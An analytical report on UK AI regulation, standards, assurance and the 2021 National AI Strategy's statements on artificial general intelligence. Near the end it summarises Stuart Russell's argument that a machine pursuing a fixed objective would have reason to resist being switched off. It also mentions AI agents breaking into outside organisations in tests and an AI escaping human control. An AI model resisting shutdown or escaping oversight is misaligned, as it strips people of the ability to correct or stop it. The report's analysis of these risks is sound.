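In *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), a briefing from BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, an expert thought the sector-led approach made sense for finance and medical devices, where regulation is mature. He was unsure that the ICO and Ofcom could handle the extra work, particularly as the Online Safety Bill was about to give Ofcom more to do. He also warned that lightly regulated activities such as recruitment might fall outside the framework. A recruiter that uses AI to reject job applicants must obey equality and data protection law, but no sector regulator exists to turn the principles into rules for recruiters.

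Sanchez-Graells (2023), a legal scholar at the University of Bristol, made the fullest attack on the white paper in *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do*. He thought the government believed it could regulate AI "without doing anything much at all". That understates the role of the central functions a little, but his detailed points are stronger. The government recognised that some risks fall between regulators' remits, yet gave no one clear responsibility for finding and closing the gaps. He was most concerned about the public sector, which in many areas has no regulator of its own, so people whose benefits or police records depend on an algorithm would get no new safeguard.

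He also found a contradiction in the case against a new regulator. The government expected one to conflict with existing regulators, but its own framework relied entirely on regulators working together. If the FCA and the ICO can agree on what fairness means, it is not obvious why a new AI authority could not join them. The government could answer that another body would make agreement harder and that setting it up would take legislation and time. The Strategy had already made the argument about speed, but it was somewhat weaker by the spring of 2023.

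Sanchez-Graells noted that the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Royal Statistical Society and the Public Law Project were also critical to varying degrees, while the Alan Turing Institute was more positive. Among academic papers, *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (2023) was also more positive, suggesting that continuing the approach might lead to more of the novel initiatives it had already produced.

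The government replied in February 2024 with DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It reported strong support and named Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the supporters. Their approval is weak evidence that the framework would control risk, because it placed no new legal duty on them. DSIT addressed some of the criticism about coordination by starting to set up the central function, with a team to assess risks across sectors. It also published guidance for regulators and asked some of them to set out their plans for AI by 30 April 2024. The executive summary makes no commitment to the "due regard" duty.

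DSIT's main concession concerned general-purpose AI. The framework regulates AI by its use, which works for a credit-scoring tool but less well for a model that can write code, give medical advice and draft phishing emails. Such a model has no single use, and its developer may have no sector regulator. DSIT now made a case for binding requirements on the few organisations that develop the most capable general-purpose systems, and accepted that "some mandatory measures will ultimately be required" in every country. It gave no date, saying the government would legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do".

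### UK legislation at the end of 2026

The UK still has no general AI law and no statute for the most capable models. The government has changed since the reply, with Labour winning the general election of July 2024. DSIT has since been abolished, leaving DCMS once again in charge of a bill that covers AI, as Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes.

The government gave mixed signals about AI legislation in October 2026. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported on 8 October that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan claimed that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could escape human control, because copyright law makes it illegal to train a leading language model in the country. A partner at the law firm CMS told Breese that this overstated the law. Developers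 who train on unlicensed material risk being sued by its owners, which is not the same as a ban. In a speech that Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* dates to 12 October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

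A week later the government did table a clause on AI, in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services. The clause followed a summer in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into outside organisations during tests. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read it far more broadly, as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and punish those that refuse. Her reading depends partly on developers counting as critical suppliers to the services the bill covers, so the scope of the power may depend on later regulations.

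The argument about a single regulator has also come back. Mondaq describes an amendment from Lord Birt to create one "Office for Cyber Resilience", because the bill covers only 12 sectors of national infrastructure. Lord Holmes, who had earlier proposed a single AI regulator in a private member's bill, supported him. The government rejected the idea, as it had rejected a single regulator for AI in 2022 and 2023.

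On 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommended targeted AI laws, along with a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of any legal power to examine a model before its release, require companies to report incidents, or stop a dangerous system. The government's AI Security Institute tests leading models, but only with the companies' voluntary cooperation.

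In late November, MPs debated the cyber bill, including the AI clause that the Lords had added. *Cyber security*, an opinion piece by Miller, whose company has a commercial interest in the subject, describes the clause as a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Reporting near misses would remain voluntary. When Dame Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

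## What did the plans for an AI Standards Hub and for AI assurance produce?

Since the government gave its AI principles no legal force, regulators needed other ways to get companies to act on them. The Strategy had relied on technical standards and AI assurance for this. The government did most of what it had promised on both. CDEI published its assurance roadmap on time, and the AI Standards Hub opened in October 2022 and was still running in 2026. But nobody has shown that the Hub gave the UK more influence over global standards, and in 2025 the government still could not judge the quality of the assurance services on the market.

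### How a voluntary standard can do a regulator's work

A technical standard is not binding in itself, but a customer can require it in a contract and Parliament can refer to it in a statute. A regulator can also accept it as evidence that a company has met a legal duty, which saves the regulator from writing all the detail itself. The UK Government wanted AI standards partly to provide "a means of compliance with requirements set out in legislation". It also hoped they would help trade, since a company that follows an international standard can show the same evidence in several countries.

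The Strategy's main example was ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) were still drafting in 2021 and released in 2023. It is a management system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its work on AI and does not set a threshold that any particular system must meet. A company that adopts it writes an AI policy, makes named people responsible, assesses the risks of its systems and their effects on people, puts controls in place, and reviews whether the controls work. The company can also choose to pay a certification body to audit it and issue a certificate. The certification body can ask the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national accreditation body, to confirm that it is competent to audit and certify.

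If the lender with the credit-scoring tool has such a certificate, the FCA knows that somebody at the bank is responsible for the tool, and that the bank has assessed the tool's risks and reviews its results. The FCA does not know whether the tool refuses too many applicants from one ethnic group, because the auditor examined the bank's management and did not test the tool for this. Another standard, ISO/IEC 24027, is more relevant because it covers methods for measuring bias, but courts and regulators must still decide how large a disparity the law should allow.

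Accredited certification was also slow to arrive. For about two years after ISO/IEC 42001 came out, a British buyer could not ask for a certificate that had UKAS's backing. UKAS was still piloting accreditation for the standard in September 2025. BSI became the first certifier to gain it in January 2026, according to BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026). Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation for AI management* (2026) reported that another certifier had followed by March.

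BSI represents the UK in ISO, helps to run the Standards Hub and sells certification against ISO/IEC 42001. When the Hub opened, BSI told Computer Weekly that this standard would be one of the most important for businesses of all sizes. That may be right, but BSI had a commercial interest in companies adopting it.

### The Hub

In the body of Pillar 3, the Strategy says the government was "exploring with stakeholders" whether to pilot an AI Standards Hub. In the list of actions at the end, the government committed to the pilot and was exploring only a toolkit to help organisations take part in standards work. The pilot went ahead, and the government chose the Alan Turing Institute to lead it, with BSI and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) as partners. Bdaily's *Government backed AI hubs launched* (2022) reported this on 12 January 2022, ten weeks before the six-month deadline. According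 to the UK government's *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence*, the purpose was to increase the country's contribution to global technical standards for AI.

The Hub opened on 12 October 2022 with an event for 1,024 people, 108 of them in person. If the deadline applied to a working pilot, the government missed it by almost seven months. The web version of the Strategy allowed up to a year, and by that timetable the Hub was about three weeks late.

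Most of what is known about the pilot comes from the *AI Standards Hub Pilot Evaluation Report* (Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco, 2023), an independent evaluation that DSIT commissioned from the consultancy Oxford Information Labs. According to the report, the government contributed about £1.3 million, and the partners contributed staff time and other help in kind. The pilot ran for six months, to March 2023. Its main product was a searchable database of 346 published and draft standards, which shows each draft's progress and when the public can comment on it. The partners also made seven online training modules and held 13 events. By the end of the pilot, 869 people had opened accounts.

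According to the AI Standards Hub's *The UK's National AI Strategy*, the government delivered the toolkit through the Hub, chiefly as training and guidance. The toolkit never became a separate product. Small companies and charities had the most to gain from the training and guidance, because they rarely have staff who can follow standards committees. One person interviewed for the evaluation complained of "very boring documents" and said standards bodies gave newcomers no introduction.

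The Hub's forum for regulators was probably its most useful part for the government's approach to regulation. Regulators had told the Hub's partners that they lacked the time to influence standards and did not understand them well enough. The forum grew from 21 people to 71, who came from 25 regulatory bodies. It addressed a weakness in the sector-led approach, because regulators can hardly recommend standards to companies if they do not know which ones exist. But attendance does not show whether any regulator changed its guidance.

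### Did the Hub increase British influence?

Unlike an ordinary training scheme, the Hub aimed for influence abroad. When the government published the evaluation, it announced that the Hub had "helped the UK have an internationally recognized voice" on AI standards, as quoted in MLex's *UK's AI Standards Hub shown to be having global influence, government says*. The evidence for this is thin. It comes mainly from a DSIT survey of the Hub's own users, which 29 people answered, about 3% of account holders. Of the 24 who answered the question on international voice, 16 (67%) agreed. The same question appears a second time in the evaluation with a different result, 56% of 25 people. This is presumably an editing slip, but it is unclear which figure belongs to the question.

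Taylor and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They warned that small changes in numbers would move the percentages a lot, and that people who had lost interest in the Hub were less likely to answer. They also reported that users knew little about what the Hub had done abroad, and that interviewees thought it too early to speak of international leadership. Their overall verdict that the pilot was "widely successful" is reasonable for six months of setting up, but it does not support the government's claim about influence.

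A direct test would count the British experts who take part in the standards committees, the drafts they lead and the British proposals that reach the final text, and compare these with the years before the Hub. The evaluators did not do this. The comparison would also have to account for work already under way, since, according to the UK Government, the UK was leading work on four ISO/IEC AI projects when the Strategy came out.

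The clearest recent case of British influence has no visible connection with the Hub. In December 2025 the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) released a European standard on the cyber security of AI systems. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on a code of practice that the UK government wrote and on guidelines that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published with its American counterpart. The UK had also initiated ETSI's group on the subject before the Strategy appeared. Government specialists who brought a finished text seem to have achieved more here than general encouragement to take part would have.

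The government commissioned a second evaluation, covering April 2023 to March 2025. Stotles' *AI Standards Hub Evaluation (Phase 2)* lists the consultancy Europe Economics as the supplier and the contract value as £49,860. The notice on Contracts Finder (2025) gives February 2026 as the end date for the work. This evaluation was better placed to measure influence than the first because it had two more years of activity to examine.

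Funding was the Hub's main problem from the beginning. The partners said that a six-month horizon and uncertain funding stopped them from making long-term plans. They wanted DSIT to keep contributing, while DSIT wanted them to find other funders and take full ownership. The Hub survived, and techUK reported that it had a slot on the main stage at the first international AI standards summit, in Seoul in December 2025. In March 2026 it held its second global summit in Glasgow, with the OECD and the UN human rights office among the organisers. The programme (AI Standards Hub, 2026) lists Florian Ostmann, who led the Hub's work at the Turing Institute, under a new post at the London School of Economics. The Hub now lists UKAS alongside its three founding partners. It names DSIT as its supporter in government, but DSIT has been abolished, so the Hub will need another.

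### How assurance works

Standards describe what a good AI system or a well-run company looks like. Assurance means checking whether a particular system or company matches that description and telling the people who need to know.

Suppose the lender buys its scoring tool from a software company. The company knows what data it used and how often the tool makes mistakes, but it also wants to sell the tool. The lender's directors need to know before they buy whether the tool is accurate and lawful. The FCA needs to know whether the lender treats its customers fairly. A refused applicant needs to know the reason and how to challenge it. None of the three can easily examine the model, and a technical report that would satisfy the FCA would be of little use to the applicant. So an assurer has to obtain reliable evidence and put it in a form that each of them can use.

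Different methods suit different parts of the job. An impact assessment, done before the bank adopts the tool, examines who might be harmed and how. A performance test measures how well the tool predicts default. A bias audit compares its results for different groups. Certification reduces the findings to a statement that a product or company has met a standard, which is easy to pass on but loses detail. Accountants developed this kind of service first, as the Strategy noted, and AI assurance shares a difficulty with accountancy because the company under examination usually pays the examiner. In accountancy, professional bodies, agreed standards and legal duties limit the damage, but AI assurance had hardly any of these in 2021.

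CDEI published *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* on 8 December 2021, two weeks before the Strategy's deadline. It identified six priorities: more demand for assurance, a competitive market to meet that demand, common standards, an accountable assurance profession, regulatory requirements that companies could have their systems checked against, and closer links between industry and independent researchers.

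These priorities depend on one another. Companies have little reason to pay for a check if no regulator or customer asks for one, and an assurer cannot certify that a tool is "fair" until somebody decides what fairness requires. In December 2021 the government had not settled its position on regulation, and the principles it later chose placed no new duty on companies. CDEI could bring people together and publish guidance, but it had no power to create the demand or set the requirements.

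### What held companies back

CDEI already had some evidence about the obstacles. *Addressing barriers to responsible innovation* (2021), a summary of its survey work, reported that 19% of the businesses that regularly used data-driven technology said they lacked the in-house skills to govern it ethically. Of those that had built it extensively into their operations, 78% wanted more legal guidance on collecting, using and sharing data. This suggests that the heaviest users were unsure what the rules meant, which was also the main complaint about the sector-led approach.

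A year later CDEI consulted industry again. *From roadmap to reality* (2022) reports the attitudes of start-ups, small firms and multinationals to assurance, and the barriers to it in recruitment, finance, and connected and automated vehicles. Finance has strong regulators and a long habit of auditing, and vehicles need approval before they go on the road. Recruitment has no regulator of its own, so independent checks could add most there, but nobody obliges recruiters to buy them. CDEI had helped the recruitment industry's trade body write guidance, which was about as far as a voluntary approach could go.

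CDEI's *Industry temperature check* (2022) recommended a "toolbox" of standards and impact assessments and mentioned certification only as something "possibly in the longer-term". This was realistic for such a young market, as UKAS did not grant its first accreditation for certifying AI management until three years later.

### The market since 2025

In September 2025 the government published a new roadmap for assurance by independent companies, the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. It put the value of the UK market at £1.01 billion in 2024 (gross value added, the measure that feeds into GDP), with about 12,500 people working in it. Ministers said the market was larger, relative to the size of the economy, than those in the United States, Germany or France. They thought it could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to the wider use of AI came down. That would take growth of about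 30% a year for eleven years, so the projection is better read as a hope than as a forecast.

The number of companies is also uncertain. In the foreword the minister counted over 524 "operating in the market", but the introduction gives an estimate of 161 "UK-based" assurance firms. The larger figure may include foreign companies or businesses that also do other work, but the government did not explain the difference. If the smaller figure is right, there are far fewer independent British assurers than the foreword suggests.

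The market had clearly grown without a law requiring anyone to use it, which is a point in favour of the 2021 plan. But the weaknesses the government listed were much like the priorities CDEI had set four years earlier. The government called the quality of services "currently unclear". It also cited research by the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools might use measures that could themselves cause harm. Technical standards were still developing. Certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them. Assurers struggled to hire people who understood machine learning, law and governance, and mostly trained their own auditors because available courses were expensive and of little practical use.

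Assurers also struggled to get access to what they were supposed to check. A full audit may need the training data, the model's internal settings and records of changes made after launch. Clients hesitate to share these because of commercial secrecy or security, or because they do not think their systems are risky. An auditor with no right to the information can examine only what the client chooses to show. The government proposed to map what assurers need and then write best-practice guidelines. It said it would "explore levers" to put the guidelines into effect later, but it did not propose a right of access.

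To improve quality, the government compared three methods.

| Method | What a buyer would learn | The government's reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Certify or register individuals | The auditor has the right skills | Training is scarce and nobody has settled the scope of the profession |
| Certify processes, such as a bias audit | The assurer's method follows a standard | Slow and costly for small firms, and good methods are still changing |
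| Accredit firms | The company is competent and impartial | Few standards exist to accredit against |

It chose the first as the best near-term option because it thought the market was too young for the others. A sensible reason for this is that a certificate for an audit method might suggest that experts agree on the method when they do not. But qualifying auditors without an agreed method is only a partial solution, and it postpones the question of what a good audit consists of.

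Work on a profession started in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, when the government launched a consortium under BCS, chaired by the technologist Emma McGuigan. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*, its tasks include a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills that assurers need. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* describes these as building blocks for a future certification scheme, probably beginning with auditors. It also says that the field still has no clear career paths and no professional body to set and uphold standards. CDEI had called for an accountable profession in December 2021, four and a half years before work on the code began.

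The 2025 roadmap also promised an £11 million fund for new ways of checking highly capable AI, with the first applications in spring 2026. NPL has since set up a Centre for AI Measurement to develop tests and help companies bring assurance tools to market. Narayan, the AI minister, expected the centre to bring industry, start-ups and researchers together to find and reduce risks early, according to ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future*.

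Some of the demand for assurance now comes from the EU. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three assessment services that BSI launched in October 2026. One tests whether applications built on large language models give correct and consistent answers, and another examines how a company manages the risks of a particular product. The third prepares makers of high-risk biometric systems for the checks that the EU's AI Act requires. Makers of some of those systems must buy an independent assessment before they can sell them in the EU. No British rule on AI requires this. However, the EU has already postponed these requirements from August 2026 to December 2027, which delays the demand they create.

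By December 2026 the trade association techUK was describing delivery of the 2025 roadmap as "well underway" in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*. techUK is one of the consortium's delivery partners, so it was partly assessing its own work. Its requests to the government are more informative. It asked for somebody to map where AI is used in energy, water, transport and similar services and who is responsible for it, and for regulators to publish shared expectations for assurance. The second request is close to CDEI's fifth priority of 2021. techUK had objected to technology-specific rules in 2021 and was now asking regulators to be more specific, though it wanted agreed expectations rather than a statute.

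### The transparency standard for public bodies

In the Strategy, the government also promised to set an example in its own use of AI. The Commission on Race and Ethnic Disparities, which the government set up in 2020, had recommended requiring public bodies to disclose algorithms that affect significant decisions about individuals. The government reported this recommendation in the Strategy but did not accept it there. It promised a cross-government standard for algorithmic transparency and pointed out that no other country had one at national level.

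This promise was one of the quickest to produce a result. The Central Digital and Data Office published a first version of the standard in November 2021, although the Strategy's summary had asked only for an analysis by the following March. The standard is essentially a form with two parts. The first briefly explains to the public what the tool does and why the organisation uses it. The second, for specialists, covers who is responsible for the tool, how it fits into the decision, what data it uses, how staff oversee it, and what risks the organisation has found and tried to reduce. By 17 December, the Office and CDEI were piloting the standard together, according to CDEI's *AI Barometer 2021* (2021).

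The first completed records appeared in 2022. An early one, from the Food Standards Agency, covered a tool that predicted which food businesses were likely to have poor hygiene, so that councils could inspect those first. The record is useful to a restaurant owner who wonders why an inspector visited, and to a journalist who wants to know whether the tool singles out certain neighbourhoods.

Few public bodies published records while doing so was voluntary. In February 2024 the government said that publication would become a requirement for central government departments, and it planned to extend this to the wider public sector later. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee still found only 33 records on the government's website in January 2025, more than three years after the standard came out. The government also published no full list of the algorithms in use, so a member of the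 public who finds no records for a department cannot tell whether it has no such tools or has not reported them.

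## What did the Strategy say about artificial general intelligence, and where did the words come from?

The Strategy's plans for standards, assurance and transparency dealt with AI that companies and public bodies were already using. The government wrote about AGI in two short passages, one near the beginning and one almost at the end. In both, it committed to taking the subject seriously but was much less definite about what it would do. It did not attribute the wording to anyone.

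### "The longer term"

The earlier passage, on pages 17 and 18, comes before the three pillars and opens with a warning about forecasts. The Strategy says that since the 1950s, cycles of hype about AI have given way to "AI winters", periods when interest and funding fall away, because the promised results always stayed "about 20 years away". It concedes that AGI might seem like science fiction, but adds that it is not only people on the margins of AI research who worry about safety and "non-human-aligned systems".

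The government's "first focus" was on the economic and social effects of systems that already existed. But it also took "the firm stance" that it must keep watching how the technology develops, treat AGI and "more general AI" as real possibilities, and actively steer AI in a "peaceful, human-aligned direction".

These commitments differ a lot in strength. Watching takes little effort, and taking a possibility seriously is an attitude rather than an action. Directing a technology is a very ambitious aim for a country whose best-known AI company, DeepMind, had belonged to Google since 2014. The passage includes no method, budget or responsible body for doing this, and none of the ten actions in Pillar 3 directly addresses it.

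The phrase "more general AI" may be the most useful in the passage. The government did not define it, but it seems to mean systems that can do many kinds of task without matching people at most of them. That was a fair description of the large language models then appearing, such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. An official who thought AGI was a fantasy could still have accepted that such systems needed watching. The government made a similar point when it wrote that many challenges from AI could emerge "much sooner" than full AGI, and compared AI with the combustion engine, the car, the computer and the internet.

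Officials ended that comparison by writing that AI could change the world "long before any system 'wakes up'". This wording implies that the danger of AGI begins when a machine becomes conscious. Researchers who worry about alignment mostly reject that idea, and so does an article the government cites on the same page.

The passage ends by turning to who uses AI and for what. Officials wrote that today's choices would decide whether AI enhances peace or causes war, and whether it strengthens democracies or emboldens authoritarian regimes. Alignment would not remove these risks, because a dictator could suppress his opponents with a system that does exactly what he wants. Alignment addresses the danger that a system pursues something nobody intended. The government had good reason to worry about both dangers, but it treated them as one problem when they need different remedies.

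### The statement in Pillar 3

The better-known sentence opens the last section of the governance pillar, on page 60. In it, the government said it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the "unforeseeable changes" this would bring to the country and the world. This is more specific than the earlier passage, which is about the possibility of AGI. The sentence gives no probability, date or example of how the harm might come about, and the government did not rank the risk against any other.

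In the next sentence officials described dangers that "must be considered here and now", such as deepfakes, misinformation from authoritarian regimes and attacks on critical infrastructure. They wanted to protect the UK from both "bad actors using AI" and "risks inherent in unsafe future versions of the technology itself". The second phrase is the closest the government came to explaining why alignment matters, because it implies that AI could cause harm without anyone intending it.

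The only legal power in the passage comes from the National Security and Investment Act, which the government said it would use to deal with "a small number of potentially concerning actors". Because the Act covers takeovers, ministers could use it to stop a hostile buyer from acquiring a British AI company, but not to stop that company from building a dangerous system itself.

The passage ends by promising that central government and the national security agencies would consider "narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue". The introduction similarly describes building on the UK's strengths in AI as a "top-level economic, security, health and wellbeing priority". The Strategy therefore treats both expanding AI and guarding against it as top-level concerns, but gives no guidance on what to do when they conflict.

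### What the three footnotes support

The statement in Pillar 3 has no footnotes. The earlier passage has three, which cite a 2016 article in *Technology Review*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and a 2021 paper by GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency.

The 2016 article is a reply in a dispute about a survey. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, had argued in his book *Superintelligence* that an AI much more capable than people could have disastrous effects. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, answered that experts did not see it as a threat. He had surveyed researchers on when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5% chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni considered that beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few of them were worried.

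Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", and he was worried. They noted that Etzioni could as easily have reported that 75% of the experts surveyed thought superintelligence inevitable. Bostrom had asked the most cited AI researchers about the danger directly, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad. Dafoe and Russell also thought it a mistake to ignore a catastrophe because it is decades away, since the same reasoning would justify ignoring climate change.

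They wrote that the risk comes from using an optimisation process more intelligent than the people who set its objectives, when the results may be unpredictable and impossible to reverse. The risk, they said, "need not arise from spontaneous malevolent consciousness". In a response that the magazine printed below the article, Etzioni apologised for quoting an insult to Bostrom and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but he still disagreed with them on many of the details.

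Russell developed the same argument in *Human Compatible*. Engineers normally build a machine to achieve a fixed objective as well as possible. People are bad at writing down everything they care about, so a very capable machine may achieve what they wrote by sacrificing what they left out. It would also have a reason to resist being switched off, since it could not then achieve its objective. Russell proposes building machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are, and that learn about them from what people do.

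A small calculation shows why a robot that is unsure of its owner's wishes does better by letting him switch it off. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that he would like a plan, making it worth 10 to him, and a 20% chance that he would hate it, making it worth −20. If the robot goes ahead, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it first gives him the chance to switch it off, he will do so only if he hates the plan, and the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. A robot that was certain of his wishes would gain nothing by waiting. The result depends on the large assumption that the owner knows what is good for him and acts on it.

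Russell wrote or co-wrote both of the sources on AI risk, which the government used to support a claim about how widely researchers shared the concern. His opinion carries weight because he co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, but he is only one researcher. The survey figures in the *Technology Review* article are better evidence for the claim, and the government did not mention them.

GCHQ's *Pioneering a New National Security* is an odder source for the government to attach to its promise to steer AI in a "peaceful, human-aligned direction", because the paper is about how the agency means to use AI in its own work. In it, GCHQ promises fairness, transparency and accountability, and software that helps analysts to decide without deciding for them. GCHQ is dismissive of AGI, writing that engineers will "certainly not" build computers that can truly replace humans in the foreseeable future,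 and that machines with "general intelligence", like HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, remain "for now, firmly the stuff of science fiction".

This can be reconciled with the Strategy, because GCHQ was writing about the foreseeable future and the government about the long term. But a reader who followed the footnote for the meaning of "human-aligned" would have found GCHQ's code of conduct and a warning against taking films too seriously. According to about:intel, which covers intelligence policy, GCHQ released the paper on 25 February 2021 and offered a vague ethical approach where a concrete one based on human rights was needed.

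GCHQ described the kind of system that worries Russell, a program trained by reinforcement learning, but did not connect it to his concern. Such a program tries out actions and keeps those that earn the most reward, which is usually a measure of what its developer wants. GCHQ's example is a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score alone. The score is a good objective for a video game, but Russell worries about tasks that have no such score, where a developer has to invent one and will probably leave something out.

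### What the government promised, and who could check it

The government's safety commitments are spread across the two passages, the list of ten actions and the summary at the front. The table lists them together, with a judgement on whether someone outside government could check that officials had kept each one.

| Commitment | Where it appears | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the evolution of AI and take the possibility of AGI seriously | "The longer term" | No. It describes an attitude |
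| Direct AI in a peaceful, human-aligned direction | "The longer term" | No. It has no owner, date or measure |
| Coordinate processes to assess long-term AI safety and risks, including government's technical expertise and the value of research infrastructure | Pillar 3 text; action 9 | Partly. An outsider could look for an evaluation, but the government did not promise to publish one |
| Set up medium and long-term horizon scanning on AI safety | Summary only | Partly. It has a deadline, but the work could stay inside government |
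| Monitor progress in AI in a "more precise and timely" way | Pillar 3 text only | Hardly. The government did not describe the monitoring it already did |
| Work with national security, defence and leading researchers on catastrophic risks | Action 10; summary | Hardly. It names no product and no researchers |
| Consider narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue | Pillar 3 text only | No. The discussions would be secret |
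| Support the safe and ethical development of AI | Pillar 3 text only | No. Almost any policy would count |
| Support safety through the National AI Research and Innovation Programme's emphasis on AI theory | Pillar 3 text only | Partly. Grants are public, but their effect on safety is hard to see |
| Use the National Security and Investment Act against concerning actors | Pillar 3 text; the Pillar 1 column of the summary | Mostly. Ministers have to publish notice of the final orders they make |
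| Review the approach to emerging technologies in a National Resilience Strategy | Pillar 3 text only | Yes, once the document is out |
| Explain how the Ministry of Defence develops and uses AI | Pillar 3 text; action 6; summary | Yes. It calls for a publication within three months |
| Update the guidance on AI ethics and safety in the public sector | Action 8; summary | Yes. It calls for published guidance |

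The commitments at the bottom of the table are the easiest to check and have the least to do with AGI. The government could publish its approach to military AI, give civil servants new guidance on using algorithms fairly, and block a takeover without anyone in government having thought about non-aligned AGI. The work closest to the statement on AGI is the assessment of long-term risk and the horizon scanning. Outsiders could have followed this work only if officials had published something about it.

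The government set a date for horizon scanning, which appears only in the summary, but not for the assessment of long-term risk, which appears only among the ten actions. If these are two separate tasks, it set a deadline only for the easier one. Neither list includes the promise to monitor progress in AI, although officials called it "critical". Similarly, the text says the research programme's work on AI theory would "support safety", but the programme's listed action concerns trustworthiness, acceptability, adoptability and transparency.

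The action on catastrophic risk uses the verb "prevent" in the Pillar 3 list but "mitigate" in the summary, which is the version a busy reader would have seen. The change matters because mitigating a risk can mean accepting that the event will happen and trying to limit the damage. That is a sensible policy for floods, but it suits non-aligned AGI much less well if Dafoe and Russell are right that the results could be irreversible. The summary also makes the action partly about advancing AI, when the original was about preventing disaster.

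### Where the words came from

There is no record of who wrote the two passages. The Office for AI published the Strategy. Its two forewords, by Nadine Dorries and Kwasi Kwarteng, then business secretary, do not mention AGI. In the acknowledgements, the government thanked the AI Council, which had run a survey with the Alan Turing Institute, and people "from across the United Kingdom" who had shared their views. It did not name the officials who drafted the text or say whose advice they took on AGI.

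The AI Council's roadmap of January 2021 is the Strategy's best-documented source, but the statement on AGI probably came from elsewhere. More than 100 other experts contributed to the roadmap, according to CMS's *AI Roadmap* (2021), and it drew on 450 responses to a call for input, as Computer Weekly's *AI Council advises government to do artificial intelligence moonshots* reported. The Council said the roadmap was not a draft strategy. Its main aim was to make the UK one of the best places in the world to live with, work with and develop AI (UK AI Council, 2021). Its closest wording to the Strategy's is an appeal to "look to the horizon and be adaptable to disruption", which may have encouraged the idea of horizon scanning. But disruption covers everything from new business models to job losses, and one can prepare for it without believing in AGI.

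The Integrated Review, the government's March 2021 review of security and foreign policy, probably explains the Strategy's language about hostile states and top-level security better than its sentence about alignment. The Strategy describes the review as a search for "new paths for UK excellence in AI to deliver prosperity and security". The review also led to the plan for a National Resilience Strategy, which the Pillar 3 passage mentions.

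A third possible source is the group of British researchers who had been writing about extreme risks for years, chiefly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. FHI noted at the time that Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the *Technology Review* article, was one of its research associates. A generalist official with no contact with this group could have picked out a five-year-old reply to Etzioni, but that is unlikely.

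The Pillar 3 passage more closely resembles *Future Proof*, a report that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published in June 2021. The report's recommendations on AI included better foresight and monitoring of progress, more technical expertise in government, and a pool of computing power for research on safety and alignment. The Pillar 3 passage promises more precise monitoring of progress and an evaluation of "technical expertise in government and the value of research infrastructure". Three matching items in one short paragraph are unlikely to be a coincidence.

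However, the think tank was not alone in making these points. In August 2021 Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published a paper arguing that governments should monitor AI progress systematically. Officials could have got the idea from them, from *Future Proof*, or from an unrecorded conversation. At least one sympathiser has since cited the AGI section as proof that *Future Proof* influenced policy at the highest levels, but confirming this would take an official's account or a draft with comments.

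The evidence suggests that someone who helped draft the Strategy knew the literature on AI risk. The Strategy's practical promises also resemble what British specialists in extreme risk were asking for that summer. The evidence does not show whether ministers discussed the sentence or even noticed it.

### Was the statement unusual?

At least 25 countries had launched AI strategies before the UK, according to *UK’s AI masterplan vs reality*, an article from the Institution of Engineering and Technology. Canada and the United Arab Emirates had theirs in 2017. The big powers had mostly treated artificial general intelligence as a distant prospect or a research topic.

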